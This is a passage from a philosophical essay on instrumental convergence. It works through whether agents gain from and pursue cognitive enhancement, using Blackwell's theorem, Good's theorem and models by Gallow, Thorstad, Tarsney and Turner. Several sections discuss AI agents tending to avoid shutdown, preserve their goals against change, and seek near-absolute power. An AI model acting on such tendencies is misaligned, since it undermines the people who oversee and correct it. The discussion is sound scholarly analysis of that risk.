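Konek's general result also assumes that the agent might face a decision at any threshold. If it certainly won't face one at a given threshold, mistakes that matter only there do no harm. Levinstein points out that people are much more likely to act on whether it will rain than on whether the number of sand grains in the Sahara is odd, so accuracy about rain should count for more. An agent whose only goal was to count the sand on Boracay would weight the two subjects very differently. How much harm incoherent beliefs do depends on their subject,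 and the agent's goal helps determine which subjects matter.

Few researchers have measured how much inconsistency harms people. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched for people who had repeatedly lost money because their preferences were circular. They found 107 relevant articles, but none described such a person. They also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The replies named ten studies, and Arkes and his colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look. They warn that this lack of evidence does not show that incoherence is harmless, since many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test.

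The few experiments in which inconsistency did cost money are more informative. Some people would rather have lottery ticket A than ticket B, but ask $3 to part with A and $5 to part with B. A trader can sell such a person B for $5, exchange it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving the person $2 poorer. In one experiment that used trades like this, the rate of these reversals fell from 33 per cent to below 5 per cent after nine rounds. In another, the number of reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. Most participants evidently became consistent once inconsistency cost them money. This fits Bostrom's claim that the value of coherence depends on the agent's situation, although a few rounds of laboratory trading don't show how quickly people notice smaller losses in ordinary life.

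Arkes and colleagues give another example of coherence without accuracy. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1 per cent sure that it does, is coherent. A similar belief within the South African government delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that HIV does cause AIDS, and 1 per cent sure that it does not, is incoherent but would have supported the treatment.

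Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2010), in *Does Consistency Predict Accuracy of Beliefs?*, surveyed economists about a screening test for prostate cancer and found that those with inconsistent beliefs tended to be more accurate than average. Arkes and colleagues report that a later version of the study found no correlation between consistency and accuracy. The study covered 125 academics and a single medical test, so it is weak evidence about beliefs in general, but it does not support the idea that making beliefs consistent also makes them true.

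Pursuing consistency can make decisions worse. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* describes a car buyer who always takes the cheapest car with an automatic transmission. This rule is consistent but silly, because it ignores safety unless two prices are equal. A better rule ignores price differences under $1,000 and then takes the safer car. Suppose car A costs $19,000 and has four safety stars, car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and car C costs $17,800 and has one. The buyer now prefers A to B and B to C because they are safer, but prefers C to A because it is $1,200 cheaper. These preferences run in a circle, yet the rule usually leads to better purchases than the consistent one. A buyer with unlimited powers of thought could weigh price against safety exactly and avoid the circle, so the tradeoff between quality and consistency comes from the buyer's limits.

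### Relying on experts

An agent's situation includes the other agents it can consult. Bostrom observes that an agent with reliable access to good expert advice may hardly need to be clever or well informed itself, and so may not care about becoming more so.

Suppose a meteorologist at the fork in storm country tells the courier for free which road will stay open, and is right on 85 mornings in 100. Without the meteorologist, learning to forecast raised the courier's probability of success from 0.60 to 0.85, at a cost of 0.02. Now the courier has a 0.85 probability of success without learning anything. If the lessons would only teach the courier to make the same forecasts as the meteorologist, they add nothing and still cost 0.02. If the courier would make different mistakes, the courier could follow the forecasts when they agree and take the hill road when they don't. This would raise the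 probability of success to about 0.876, a gain slightly larger than the cost of learning.

To benefit fully from the meteorologist, the courier has to know whom to ask. Suppose two people wait at the fork, the meteorologist and someone who names a road by tossing a coin, and there is time to ask only one. A courier who can't tell them apart is equally likely to ask either, and succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.675. A courier who can recognize the meteorologist succeeds with probability 0.85, so this ability raises the probability of success by 0.175.

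Telling the two people apart helps more if the second is a rival who always names the closed road. Advice from one of them picked at random is then right on only 42.5 mornings in 100, so a courier who can't tell them apart does best to ignore both and take the hill road, which succeeds with probability 0.60. Recognizing the meteorologist raises the probability of success to 0.85. This gain of 0.25 is the same as the gain from learning to forecast when there was nobody to ask. With advisers available, a courier may need to know whom to trust instead of how to forecast the weather.

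Judging advisers may be much easier than doing their job. Over 20 mornings the meteorologist will be right about 17 times and the coin-tosser about 10, so a courier who can remember and count will soon be able to tell them apart without learning any meteorology. If advisers give probabilities, the courier can use Levinstein's method of scoring beliefs, which applies to other people's beliefs as well as one's own. Both methods need a record of past advice. A courier with a single parcel to deliver would have to rely on somebody else's record and decide whether to trust that person.

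Checking whether an adviser's opinions are coherent is a poor substitute for checking their track record. Konek remarks that both conspiracy theorists and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of prediction) may be perfectly coherent.

The right adviser also depends on the decision. Levinstein suggests that someone planning a picnic needs to know roughly whether rain is more or less probable than not. For someone considering fire insurance, the difference between a 0.01 and a 0.0001 probability that the house will burn down matters a lot. An adviser who can tell likely events from unlikely ones but can't distinguish these two small probabilities is good enough for the picnic but not for the insurance. People with different plans could therefore disagree about which of two advisers is better, even if they agreed completely about both advisers' records.

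### When one source is better for every agent

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when such disagreement is impossible. His theorem compares sources of information, such as advisers, instruments or senses. One source is a garbled version of another if someone could produce its reports by randomly altering the other's reports, without looking at the world again. For example, reversing a random fifth of a perfect weather forecast's announcements produces a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time. Reversing a random third of that forecast's announcements produces one that is right 60 per cent of the time.

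Blackwell's theorem is that information source A is at least as good as source B for every decision problem if and only if B is a garbled version of A. "Every decision problem" covers any goal, any set of available acts and any starting probabilities. The theorem assumes that both sources are free and that the agent makes the best use of whichever it has.

Half of this is easy to prove. An agent that has A can garble A's reports, for instance by rolling dice, and then do whatever it would have done with B. It can therefore do at least as well with A as with B. The walker in the previous section expected 78.8 with the 80 per cent forecast and 70 with the 60 per cent one. By this argument, no change in the walker's preferences could make the 60 per cent forecast better.

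The other half of the theorem is that if B is not a garbled version of A, there is at least one decision problem in which B is better. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proved this only for a world with two possible states. Sherman and Stein then proved it for sources with a finite number of possible reports, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof without this restriction. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* treats a source of information as a limit on how closely an agent can match its acts to the state of the world. One source is better than another for every agent when it permits every pattern of matching that the other permits.

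For example, a world might have four equally likely states, labeled 00, 01, 10 and 11. Sensor X reveals the first bit and sensor Y reveals the second, so neither source is a garbled version of the other. The table gives the expected score for agents that get 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise.

| What the agent must guess | No sensor | X only | Y only | Both bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
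| The second bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the bits match | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An agent rewarded for guessing the first bit gains 0.5 from X and nothing from Y. For an agent rewarded for guessing the second bit, Y is more useful than X. Both rankings are correct. Y's reports contain no information about the first bit and X's contain none about the second, so altering one set of reports cannot reproduce the other.

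If the extra bit is free, a sensor that shows both bits is at least as good as X or Y for any goal, because hiding one of the bits turns it into X or Y. But if the full sensor costs 0.1 more than X, an agent that cares only about the first bit should buy X.

In the bottom row of the table, an agent that must guess whether the bits match gains nothing from X or Y alone, but gains 0.5 from having both. The value of an ability can therefore depend on the agent's other abilities as well as on its goal, so testing abilities one at a time may miss some that are valuable in combination. A ranking that holds for every goal is more robust when the agent gains another source of information. Blackwell showed that if B is a garbled version of A, adding the same independent source to each doesn't reverse their order.

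Agents that disagree about X and Y might compromise on the least informative source that is at least as good as either one for every goal. Here the only candidate is a sensor that shows both bits. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) proves that such a source does not always exist.

The theorem compares sources of information, so it applies most directly to perception and forecasting, and to memory when we treat an agent's records as a source it can consult. It doesn't rank skills that let an agent do something new, such as drive through floodwater. Within its scope, it separates the enhancements that all agents can agree on from those they may dispute. When an agent adds to its information, what it had before is a garbled version of the new total, because the agent could discard the addition. Agents with any goals can therefore agree that a free addition will not lower their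 expected utility, as Good showed.

They may disagree when they have the time or money for only one enhancement and must choose between candidates like X and Y. A better memory for numbers and a better eye for clouds are probably such a pair. Bostrom's sand-counting agent should choose the memory, and the courier in storm country should choose the eye for clouds.

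## The view that usefulness does not predict what an agent will pursue

An agent may know exactly which ability would help it most and still do better not to seek it. People often assume otherwise. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online text about advanced AI from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter probably helps with whatever one wants. Gallow and Thorstad reject this inference.

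### Having an ability and seeking it

Gallow splits Bostrom's convergence thesis into two claims. The first is that certain things, such as technology and greater intelligence, would help most agents who had them. The second is that it would be rational for most agents to pursue those things. Only the second predicts behaviour, and Gallow thinks it doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth and would probably fail. The phrase "will be incentivised" blurs the difference because it can express either claim.

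Being able to forecast adds 0.25 to the probability that the courier in storm country delivers on time. But suppose that taking lessons lowers that probability by 0.02. If fewer than 8 students in 100 learn to forecast, the expected gain from enrolling is less than 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02, so the courier should not enrol. Even a courier who was certain to learn to forecast should skip the lessons if spending the same time on something else, such as finding a third road, would help more.

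Thorstad adds that agents have more than one goal. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. An agent could turn down an enhancement that would serve most of its goals if getting it meant stealing computers. This argument does not apply to an agent with a single goal, such as Bostrom's sand-counter, though such an agent still has to consider the time and risk of failure involved in pursuing an enhancement.

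Grace, arguing as devil's advocate in the reading group on *Superintelligence*, observed that greater intelligence looks useful for almost anything, yet adults devote little effort to raising their own. Grace argued that such efforts are rarely as worthwhile as the other things they could do. The example is good evidence that usefulness alone doesn't predict what an agent will pursue. It is weaker evidence about machines, because adults have few effective ways to become more intelligent, while a program might be able to add hardware or rewrite itself. Many adults also work hard at acquiring knowledge, which counts as cognitive enhancement in the broad sense used here.

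An agent that modifies its own mind also risks changing its goals, as Omohundro recognized. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that a machine's incentives to improve itself are more complicated than the classic arguments assume. In a forum comment posted as petersalib, Salib explains that an AI faces the same risk if it builds a successor instead. Either way, the improved system would want to keep its new goals, so the original couldn't count on it to restore the old ones.

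Suppose the courier is a machine, and learning to forecast might change its goal so that it never delivers anything. If we ignore other drawbacks, learning is worthwhile in storm country as long as the chance of such a change is below about 29 per cent. In calm country, where forecasting raises the probability of success only from 0.95 to 0.96, the chance must be below about 1 per cent. The careful self-study that Omohundro expects might lower this risk. Some enhancements, such as running the same program on a faster processor, are also much less likely than others to change the machine's goal.

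### Choosing desires at random

These examples show that an agent can have good reason not to pursue a useful ability, but they do not show how often this happens. To study this, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes we know nothing about what it wants. Sia's desires assign a number to each "world", or complete way that history might go, with higher numbers for worlds it likes better. Gallow draws these numbers at random and asks which acts they would make rational.

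The draw has to meet three conditions. Every world has the same expected value, so we have no reason to think Sia will like one better than another. The value of each world is as likely to be a given amount above this expectation as the same amount below it. The values are also independent, so knowing how much Sia likes some worlds doesn't help us predict how much Sia likes the rest. Gallow also treats the act Sia chose as part of the world, so Sia can care about the act itself. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might dislike being interrupted by a programme of self-improvement.

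Gallow's Proposition 3 is that for any two acts A and B, random desires are as likely to favour A as B. To see why, write the difference between their expected utilities as

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ [P(W, given A) − P(W, given B)] × D(W), summed over the worlds W

where D(W) is how far Sia's liking for W lies above or below the common expectation. Now reverse the sign of every D(W). By the second and third conditions, the reversed desires are exactly as probable as the originals, and an agent that preferred A now prefers B. For every way of favouring A there is an equally probable way of favouring B. If A is "enhance yourself, then do this" and B is "do that without enhancing yourself", neither has an advantage.

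With three or more acts, though, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Proposition 4 adds the assumption that the values come from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread for every world. An act's expected utility is an average of the values of the worlds it might lead to. If there are many such worlds, high and low values tend to cancel out, so the expected utility is usually close to the middle. If an act is certain to lead to one world, nothing cancels out, so its expected utility is more likely to be very high or very low. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

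| Act leads to | Gallow's measure | Probability that the act is best |
|---|---|---|
| One world, for certain | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Either of two worlds, equally likely | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Any of four worlds, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.29 |

These probabilities match those in Gallow's example with three acts. The certain act is also the most likely to be the worst, again with probability 0.38. The bias is limited because, by Proposition 3, an act beats any particular rival only half the time, so it can't be the best act more than half the time.

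Gallow thinks this bias may count slightly against cognitive enhancement. Sia can't tell which choices it will make once it is smarter, so enhancing itself seems to leave more to chance. Whether it does depends on how much detail the worlds contain. Suppose the courier in storm country either takes the hill road every day or follows a forecast that is right 85 per cent of the time, whichever road the storm closes.

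| What a world records | Hill road every day | Following the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the courier can forecast, and whether the parcel arrives | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus which road closes and which one the courier takes | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Forecasting makes the delivery more predictable but the route less so. In comments on an online draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow says that what matters is how predictable the whole of history is. That favours the more detailed description, which includes the route, and on that description enhancement does leave more to chance. But an agent that cared only about deliveries would have no reason to mind a less predictable route.

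### The biases Gallow finds

Gallow extends the analysis to agents that make several choices in sequence. A "resolute" agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want at each later stage and chooses with that in mind. In one of Gallow's cases, this leads it to pay to remain ignorant. Gallow finds that both kinds favour acts that allow more choices later.

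Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, is offered a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it will wait on the first day with probability 4/5, because four of the five prizes come later. But this is not a bias towards staying alive. Gallow describes another game in which Sia can either stop and be safe or play Russian roulette, and it gets the same choice again each time it survives. Random desires usually favour playing, because more plans involve playing at least once than stopping immediately.

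Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will choose between a and b later, and changing its desires now would guarantee that it chose a. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever of two possible worlds it values more, and if it changes them, it gets a third. When the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times in three. This strengthens Salib's point, because random agents tend to protect their goals, and an enhancement might alter those goals.

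Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping choices open and preserving desires, but does not list one towards cognitive enhancement. If enhancement opened up new choices, the bias towards keeping choices open might favour it, but the bias towards leaving less to chance could cancel this out.

### The reply from the forum

The main objection in the comments on Gallow's draft is that none of the models includes an action that works like enhancement. The reader who raised it says that instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue one's goals later, and that Gallow's one-off decisions have no later stage. The section on sequences does include later stages, but no action in it makes the agent's later actions more effective.

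The reader proposed a model in which the state of the world is a list of 1,000 numbers and the agent acts a million times. Ordinary actions make small changes to the numbers. Other actions represent enhancing cognition, improving technology and acquiring resources. Enhanced cognition lets the agent predict the effects of its later actions more precisely, better technology increases or changes what those actions do, and resources can give it more control over the numbers. The agent's utility depends on the entire history of the list, and the modeller draws the utility function at random. The reader expected most such agents to make improvements early and use the extra control afterwards.

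Gallow replied that the propositions cover this case too. A resolute agent chooses a complete plan for all million steps, and Proposition 3 applies to any two such plans. Gallow saw two opposing biases. An improvement makes more choices available, so more plans begin with one, but those plans leave more to chance. Gallow had "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

The reader answered that we should ask whether the best plan is likely to begin with an improvement, not how one plan compares with another. To remove both of Gallow's biases, the reader simplified the model so that it had no chance events and a fixed number of available actions. An ordinary edit changes a number by 0.01, but after improving its technology the agent can change one by 0.1. Any plan that begins with the improvement is as likely to be better than a given plan without it as to be worse. Yet almost all of the best plans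 could begin with the improvement.

Whether an ability is useful and whether an agent will pursue it are different questions. In the simplified model, the answer to the second depends on Gallow's independence condition, which says that how much the agent likes one complete history is independent of how much it likes any other. Under this condition, the best history is equally likely to follow from any first action, because the same number of histories follow from each, so improving technology has no advantage. It does have one if the agent values similar histories alike, because small changes then lead only to histories it likes about equally, while larger changes can lead to much better ones.

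Nobody in the exchange built the model, and Thorstad and Tarsney, who both discuss earlier formal work on convergence, report no version of it. The reader also pointed out that cognitive enhancement is harder to model than technology, because modeling it would require an agent with a limited ability to predict.

### Do agents value similar worlds alike?

Suppose the courier can learn to forecast which road will close before setting out, without using any time or resources. Without a forecast, there are two plans, taking the hill road or the coast road. With one, there are four, because the courier can also follow the forecast or do the opposite. There are eight possible worlds, which differ in whether the courier learned to forecast, which road closed and which road the courier took. If we draw a value for each world independently from the same normal distribution, the courier's goals need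 not involve parcels. The best of the four plans then beats the best of the two about 54% of the time, because having more plans slightly outweighs the greater role of chance.

The advantage is so small partly because these random couriers care as much about whether they have learned to forecast as about anything that happens on the road. If a courier instead gives two worlds the same value when they differ only in whether the courier learned, learning can never make that courier worse off. About 38 in 100 such couriers gain from learning, and the other 62 are indifferent because they would take the same road whatever the forecast was. If learning had even a tiny downside, those 62 would refuse it.

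Several readers of Gallow's draft objected to the independence condition because they expected real agents to value similar worlds similarly. Someone who enjoys a walk on a beach with a million grains of sand, for example, will probably enjoy it as much with a million and one. One reader suggested drawing desires from a Gaussian process, a standard way of generating random functions that give nearby points similar values. The objection seems correct, and removing the condition makes the case for an enhancement with no drawback much stronger. But as the 62 indifferent couriers show, it doesn't follow that most agents would accept an enhancement that has one.

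Valuing similar worlds alike can also weaken the case for convergence. Thorstad examines a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues in which an agent moves between states over many steps and receives a reward in each state. They proved that, under certain conditions, when one act keeps more options open than another, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the first act as favour the second. Shutting down leaves the agent in a single state for ever, so most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding it.

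Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to go there, which would be an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that means giving up the principle that more states make an option more attractive, on which the argument about shutdown depends.

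What an agent gains from an enhancement depends on how differently it values the new options, so an argument that enhancement is attractive because it creates options can't rely on counting them. A courier who learns forty tunes to whistle, for example, has forty new ways to make each journey but is no more likely to arrive by noon.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about trained agents from shuffled or randomly drawn values. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the mathematical possibility of the reverse preference does not mean Thorstad could easily have ended up with it. A random draw is a reasonable way to represent complete ignorance about an agent's goals, but if we know how its makers trained it, that is better evidence of whether it will want to enhance itself.

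### What enhancement has to compete with

Gallow's billionaire and Grace's adults both have better options. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that to say an act "promotes" a goal is always to compare it with some other particular act. Philosophers often say that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this requires something to compare the act with. Doing nothing can't be the standard comparison, because sometimes doing nothing is what works. Sharadin's example is a job applicant who is certain to be hired unless he does something, such as asking about his application.

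A harmless fact about what is useful to an agent can sound alarming if we leave out the alternative it is being compared with. For almost any goal Brett might have, cooking and eating people is more likely to achieve it than cooking and eating poison. This is a reason to fear Brett only if he is likely to face a choice between the two.

Sharadin applies the argument to acquiring physical resources, but it works equally well for cognitive enhancement. Learning to forecast helps an agent making deliveries in storm country arrive on time if the alternative is setting out uninformed, but not if the alternative is asking a free and equally reliable meteorologist. So whether enhancement is useful can depend on what it is compared with.

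Sharadin also argues that an agent with almost any goal does better with extreme resources than with none, but that for many goals it does no better with extreme resources than with moderate ones. For example, a dollar buys a stick of gum as surely as a million dollars would. Sharadin allows that having more might always help with an open-ended goal, such as calculating digits of pi, but pursuing an extreme amount can be harder than pursuing a moderate one and can fail in worse ways. By the same reasoning, an agent with an open-ended goal might prefer to pursue a modest upgrade to its mind rather than a complete redesign, even if it would like to have the redesigned mind.

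Sharadin doesn't estimate how often an agent would have a better option than enhancing itself. If an agent's other options are usually poor, it may choose to enhance itself repeatedly. The argument doesn't refute the convergence thesis for those agents, but it means that defenders of the thesis must say what else an agent could do with its time and resources.

### Agents with a chance of near-absolute power

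Tarsney also considers an agent with random desires, but defends part of the thesis without assuming independence. The argument requires only that no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of desires is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. A position is more powerful if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

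Tarsney proves that a random agent choosing between two positions is more likely to choose the one that offers every lottery the other does and some extra ones. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position. Free information never reduces the range of lotteries, so a random agent is at least as likely to accept it as to refuse it. Tarsney also counts what an agent gains by improving its own cognition as free information.

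This conclusion differs from Gallow's mainly because Tarsney's outcomes don't record whether the agent acquired the information. If they did, and the agent cared about that, refusing the information would lead to outcomes that accepting it could not. In effect, Tarsney describes the couriers who don't care whether they have learned to forecast, and none of them lose by learning for free.

Most choices involve giving something up, and Tarsney's result is much weaker for those choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One ability lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the expected utility of each ability to two agents.

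| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The ability to avoid a single disaster is more useful to the easy-to-please agent, while the ability to pursue a single success is more useful to the hard-to-please one. Which ability a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how common each type is, and we can't work that out if we know nothing about agents' goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem. An agent choosing between two enhancements, or between an enhancement and more money, will often have options that the theory can't rank.

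The problem largely disappears for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Hardly any position could be better than that, whatever the agent wants, so it may accept large sacrifices or risks to reach it. Tarsney expects convergence to predict more about such agents than about those in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals are far from absolute power, and seeking it is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

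For cognitive enhancement, this supports Bostrom's special case of an agent that could become the first superintelligence, provided that greater intelligence would bring it that much power. An agent surrounded by others of similar ability might make only slightly better decisions after the same enhancement, so whether the enhancement is worthwhile would depend on the agent's goals, what it would have to give up, and its alternatives. Tarsney does not calculate how likely a random agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off, but leaves this for future work.

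## Can knowing more leave an agent worse off?

According to Good's theorem, an agent should never refuse information that takes no time or effort to acquire and process, provided that the agent maximizes expected utility, will continue to do so, and lives in a world that does not react to what the agent learns. When one of these conditions fails, an agent can be right to refuse such information.

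Cases where knowing more leaves an agent worse off could count against intelligence in general or only against knowing particular facts. If opening an envelope would leave an agent worse off, it can keep the envelope closed and still benefit from its intelligence. But if the agent would have worked out the contents anyway, or if other people treat it differently because it could, the ability itself causes the harm. Depending on which assumption has failed, the agent may be able to avoid the harm by reasoning better, committing to a plan, or keeping what it knows secret.

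### Threats that cannot reach their target

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gave examples of weaknesses that help in bargaining. A threat works only on someone who receives and understands it, so a person who can't receive messages has some protection.

Suppose a bandit with a reputation for carrying out threats writes to the courier, promising to bring down a cliff on the hill road unless the courier leaves $10 at the fork. The landslide would cost the courier $50, so a courier who reads the letter pays. If the bandit knows that the courier can't read, the bandit has nothing to gain by sending the letter, so the courier keeps the $10.

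Seeming unable to reason can help too. Schelling imagines a man who comes to the door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because the threat would be harder to believe from someone who seemed calm and sensible.

The courier's illiteracy helps only because the bandit knows about it. A courier who secretly learned to read would receive no more threats than before and could also read the notices about closed roads. A courier who could convincingly promise never to pay would also be safe, but that promise is hard to believe when paying $10 would prevent a loss of $50. Bostrom suggests that an agent able to change its own goals could solve this problem by making it a final goal to keep its earlier commitments, and letting others verify the change.

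The two remedies conflict. Others can verify an agent's commitment only if they can inspect its mind, and an agent whose mind is open to inspection couldn't hide its ability to read.

### News that destroys insurance

Information can also do harm by reaching everyone at once. Hirshleifer (1971) argued in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that a community of risk-averse people might pay an informant to keep quiet, even if the news was true and free.

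Suppose, for example, that blight will destroy the whole crop of one of two farmers, East or West, with equal probability, and the other will harvest 100 sacks of corn. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks, so an extra sack matters more to a farmer who has few. Without an agreement, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If they agree in advance to split the surviving crop, each is certain to get 50 sacks, which have a utility of about 7.07.

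Suppose that, before the farmers have signed, someone announces whose crop will fail. The lucky farmer then has no reason to share and won't sign. Before the announcement, each farmer's expected utility therefore falls back to 5. Since 25 sacks for certain also have a utility of 5, each would give up as many as 25 of the 50 sacks to prevent the announcement.

Signing earlier would save the agreement. Better reasoning wouldn't, because neither farmer has made a mistake. Hirshleifer points out that later news of this kind can't harm people who have already traded to the positions they want. The signed contract commits the lucky farmer to share, so both can listen to the announcement safely.

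The harm also depends on people having risks to share. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, everybody owns the same claims to next year's corn, which will be plentiful with probability 0.6 and scarce with probability 0.4. A public announcement of which it will be changes the price of the claims but not what anyone eats, so it is worth nothing. If only one person received the news, that person could sell the claims that were about to become worthless and would expect a utility of 10.21 instead of 9.54, entirely at the expense of the others.

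News can also help people prepare. Suppose the announcement came early enough for the unlucky farmer to replant and save some corn. If the farmers had no contract by then, both would be better off than under the old agreement only if replanting saved more than about 17 sacks. The paper *The Two Faces of Information* combines these effects in one model. It finds that public information helps people protect themselves but restricts the insurance they can trade. It also finds that public information is undesirable where market insurance is the better protection, even if the information is free and precise.

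### When others know that one knows

Suppose instead that only East can find out whose crop will fail. If West doesn't suspect this, East signs when East's own crop will fail and refuses when West's will. If West knows that East has looked, West realizes that East will sign only when East has nothing to share, so West refuses to sign.

| What happens before they can sign | East's expected utility | West's expected utility |
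|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| East looks and West does not suspect it | 8.54 | 3.54 |
| East looks and West knows it | 5.00 | 5.00 |

East has the same information in the last two rows. Only West's knowledge of East differs, and it turns a gain into a loss.

*The Positive Value of Information* (Neyman, 1991) generalizes this reply. People usually show that information hurts a player by comparing the equilibria of two games, one in which the player lacks the information and one in which the player has it. (In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.) But the other players know which game they are in, so their information has changed too. Neyman argues that we should embed both situations in one larger game and change only the first player's information. That player then cannot be worse off at equilibrium.

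In the farmers' case, suppose West can't tell whether East has looked and thinks the probability that East has is k. Signing is worth 7.07 × (1 − k/2) to West and refusing is worth 5, so West signs if k is below about 0.59. When West signs, East expects 8.54 after looking and 7.07 without looking. If k is higher, West refuses and East expects 5 either way. Looking never leaves East worse off, because an informed East can always do what an uninformed one would have done.

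This does not fully solve East's problem. If East can look for free and without being detected, it gains by looking whenever West would sign. West can work this out, so it finds it hard to believe that East hasn't looked, and it won't sign. East then expects only 5, and would do better if West could see that looking was impossible.

Here an ability can be a handicap, just as knowing a fact can. If East is trained to spot sick leaves, leaving an envelope closed won't keep East from noticing the blight. Other things being equal, a farmer with a reputation for judging crops well will find it harder to get insurance than one who is thought to judge them badly. East could remove this disadvantage and keep the skill by signing the contract in winter, before there are any leaves to look at.

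All these cases depend on conflict between the players. *Positive value of information in games* (2003) identifies a class of interactions in which everyone benefits from more information. In these interactions, one set of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other. For example, if two couriers share a parcel and both want only to get it delivered, neither has any reason to exploit what the other knows.

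### An agent that will not keep to its plan

An agent can have a similar conflict with itself. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study an agent with time-inconsistent preferences, meaning that tomorrow it will want to act differently from how it now wants itself to act tomorrow. The agent can consume something that affects its later welfare by an unknown amount, and it can learn more about that amount for free. They show that if the agent can't commit itself in advance, it may stop learning before it knows the amount.

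Suppose a smoker always gives later consequences half the weight of immediate ones. Smoking a cigarette tomorrow would bring a pleasure of 5 and, years later, a harm that is equally likely to be 8 or 20. Today the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so they count equally. Either harm is greater than the pleasure, so the smoker wants not to smoke tomorrow. Tomorrow, however, the pleasure will be immediate and the harm will count for only half as much.

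| What the smoker knows tomorrow | Pleasure against half the harm | Smokes? | Result as judged today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more (average harm 14) | 5 against 7 | No | 0 |
| The harm is 20 | 5 against 10 | No | 0 |
| The harm is 8 | 5 against 4 | Yes | 5 − 8 = −3 |

Judged today, learning the truth has an expected value of −1.5, because half the time it leads the smoker to have a cigarette they would now prefer to avoid. A smoker who doesn't learn the truth stays frightened enough to abstain. If the harm might also turn out to be only 2, smoking would sometimes be worthwhile even by today's judgment, and the smoker would have to weigh that benefit of learning against the temptation.

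A smoker who could lock the cigarettes away would lose nothing by learning how harmful they are. Secrecy is no use, because the smoker would have to hide the information from themselves. Better reasoning doesn't help either, since the smoker already judges the harm correctly, and it could even make things worse. A smoker able to infer the harm from scattered evidence would find it hard to stay ignorant, and so would have more need to lock the cigarettes away.

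Other agents have grounds to worry about how they will reason later. Good's theorem assumes that an agent is certain it will revise its probabilities correctly. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent without this certainty can be rationally required to reject free, relevant information.

For example, suppose the courier in storm country can hear a forecast that names the right road on 85 mornings in 100, but with probability x gets confused and takes the road it didn't name. The courier then succeeds with probability 0.85(1 − x) + 0.15x. When x is above about 0.36, this is less than the 0.60 from always taking the hill road, so the courier should refuse to listen. Better reasoning would prevent the confusion, which is a reason to improve the courier's reasoning before giving it more information.

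### Paying 90 paperclips not to know

In Gallow's example Pay for Ignorance, the agent is neither tempted nor muddled. Sia, the superintelligent agent from the previous section, now wants only paperclips and values each one equally. Yesterday a predictor analysed Sia's program and predicted whether Sia would hand over one paperclip at the second of two stages. If it predicted that Sia would, it gave Sia 100 paperclips in advance. The predictor is never wrong, and Sia knows all this.

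At stage one, Sia can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. If Sia declines, the predictor reveals the prediction. At stage two, Sia either hands over the one paperclip or keeps it.

Sia is an evidential decision theorist, meaning it chooses the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. It is also a sophisticated chooser, so it first works out what it would do at stage two.

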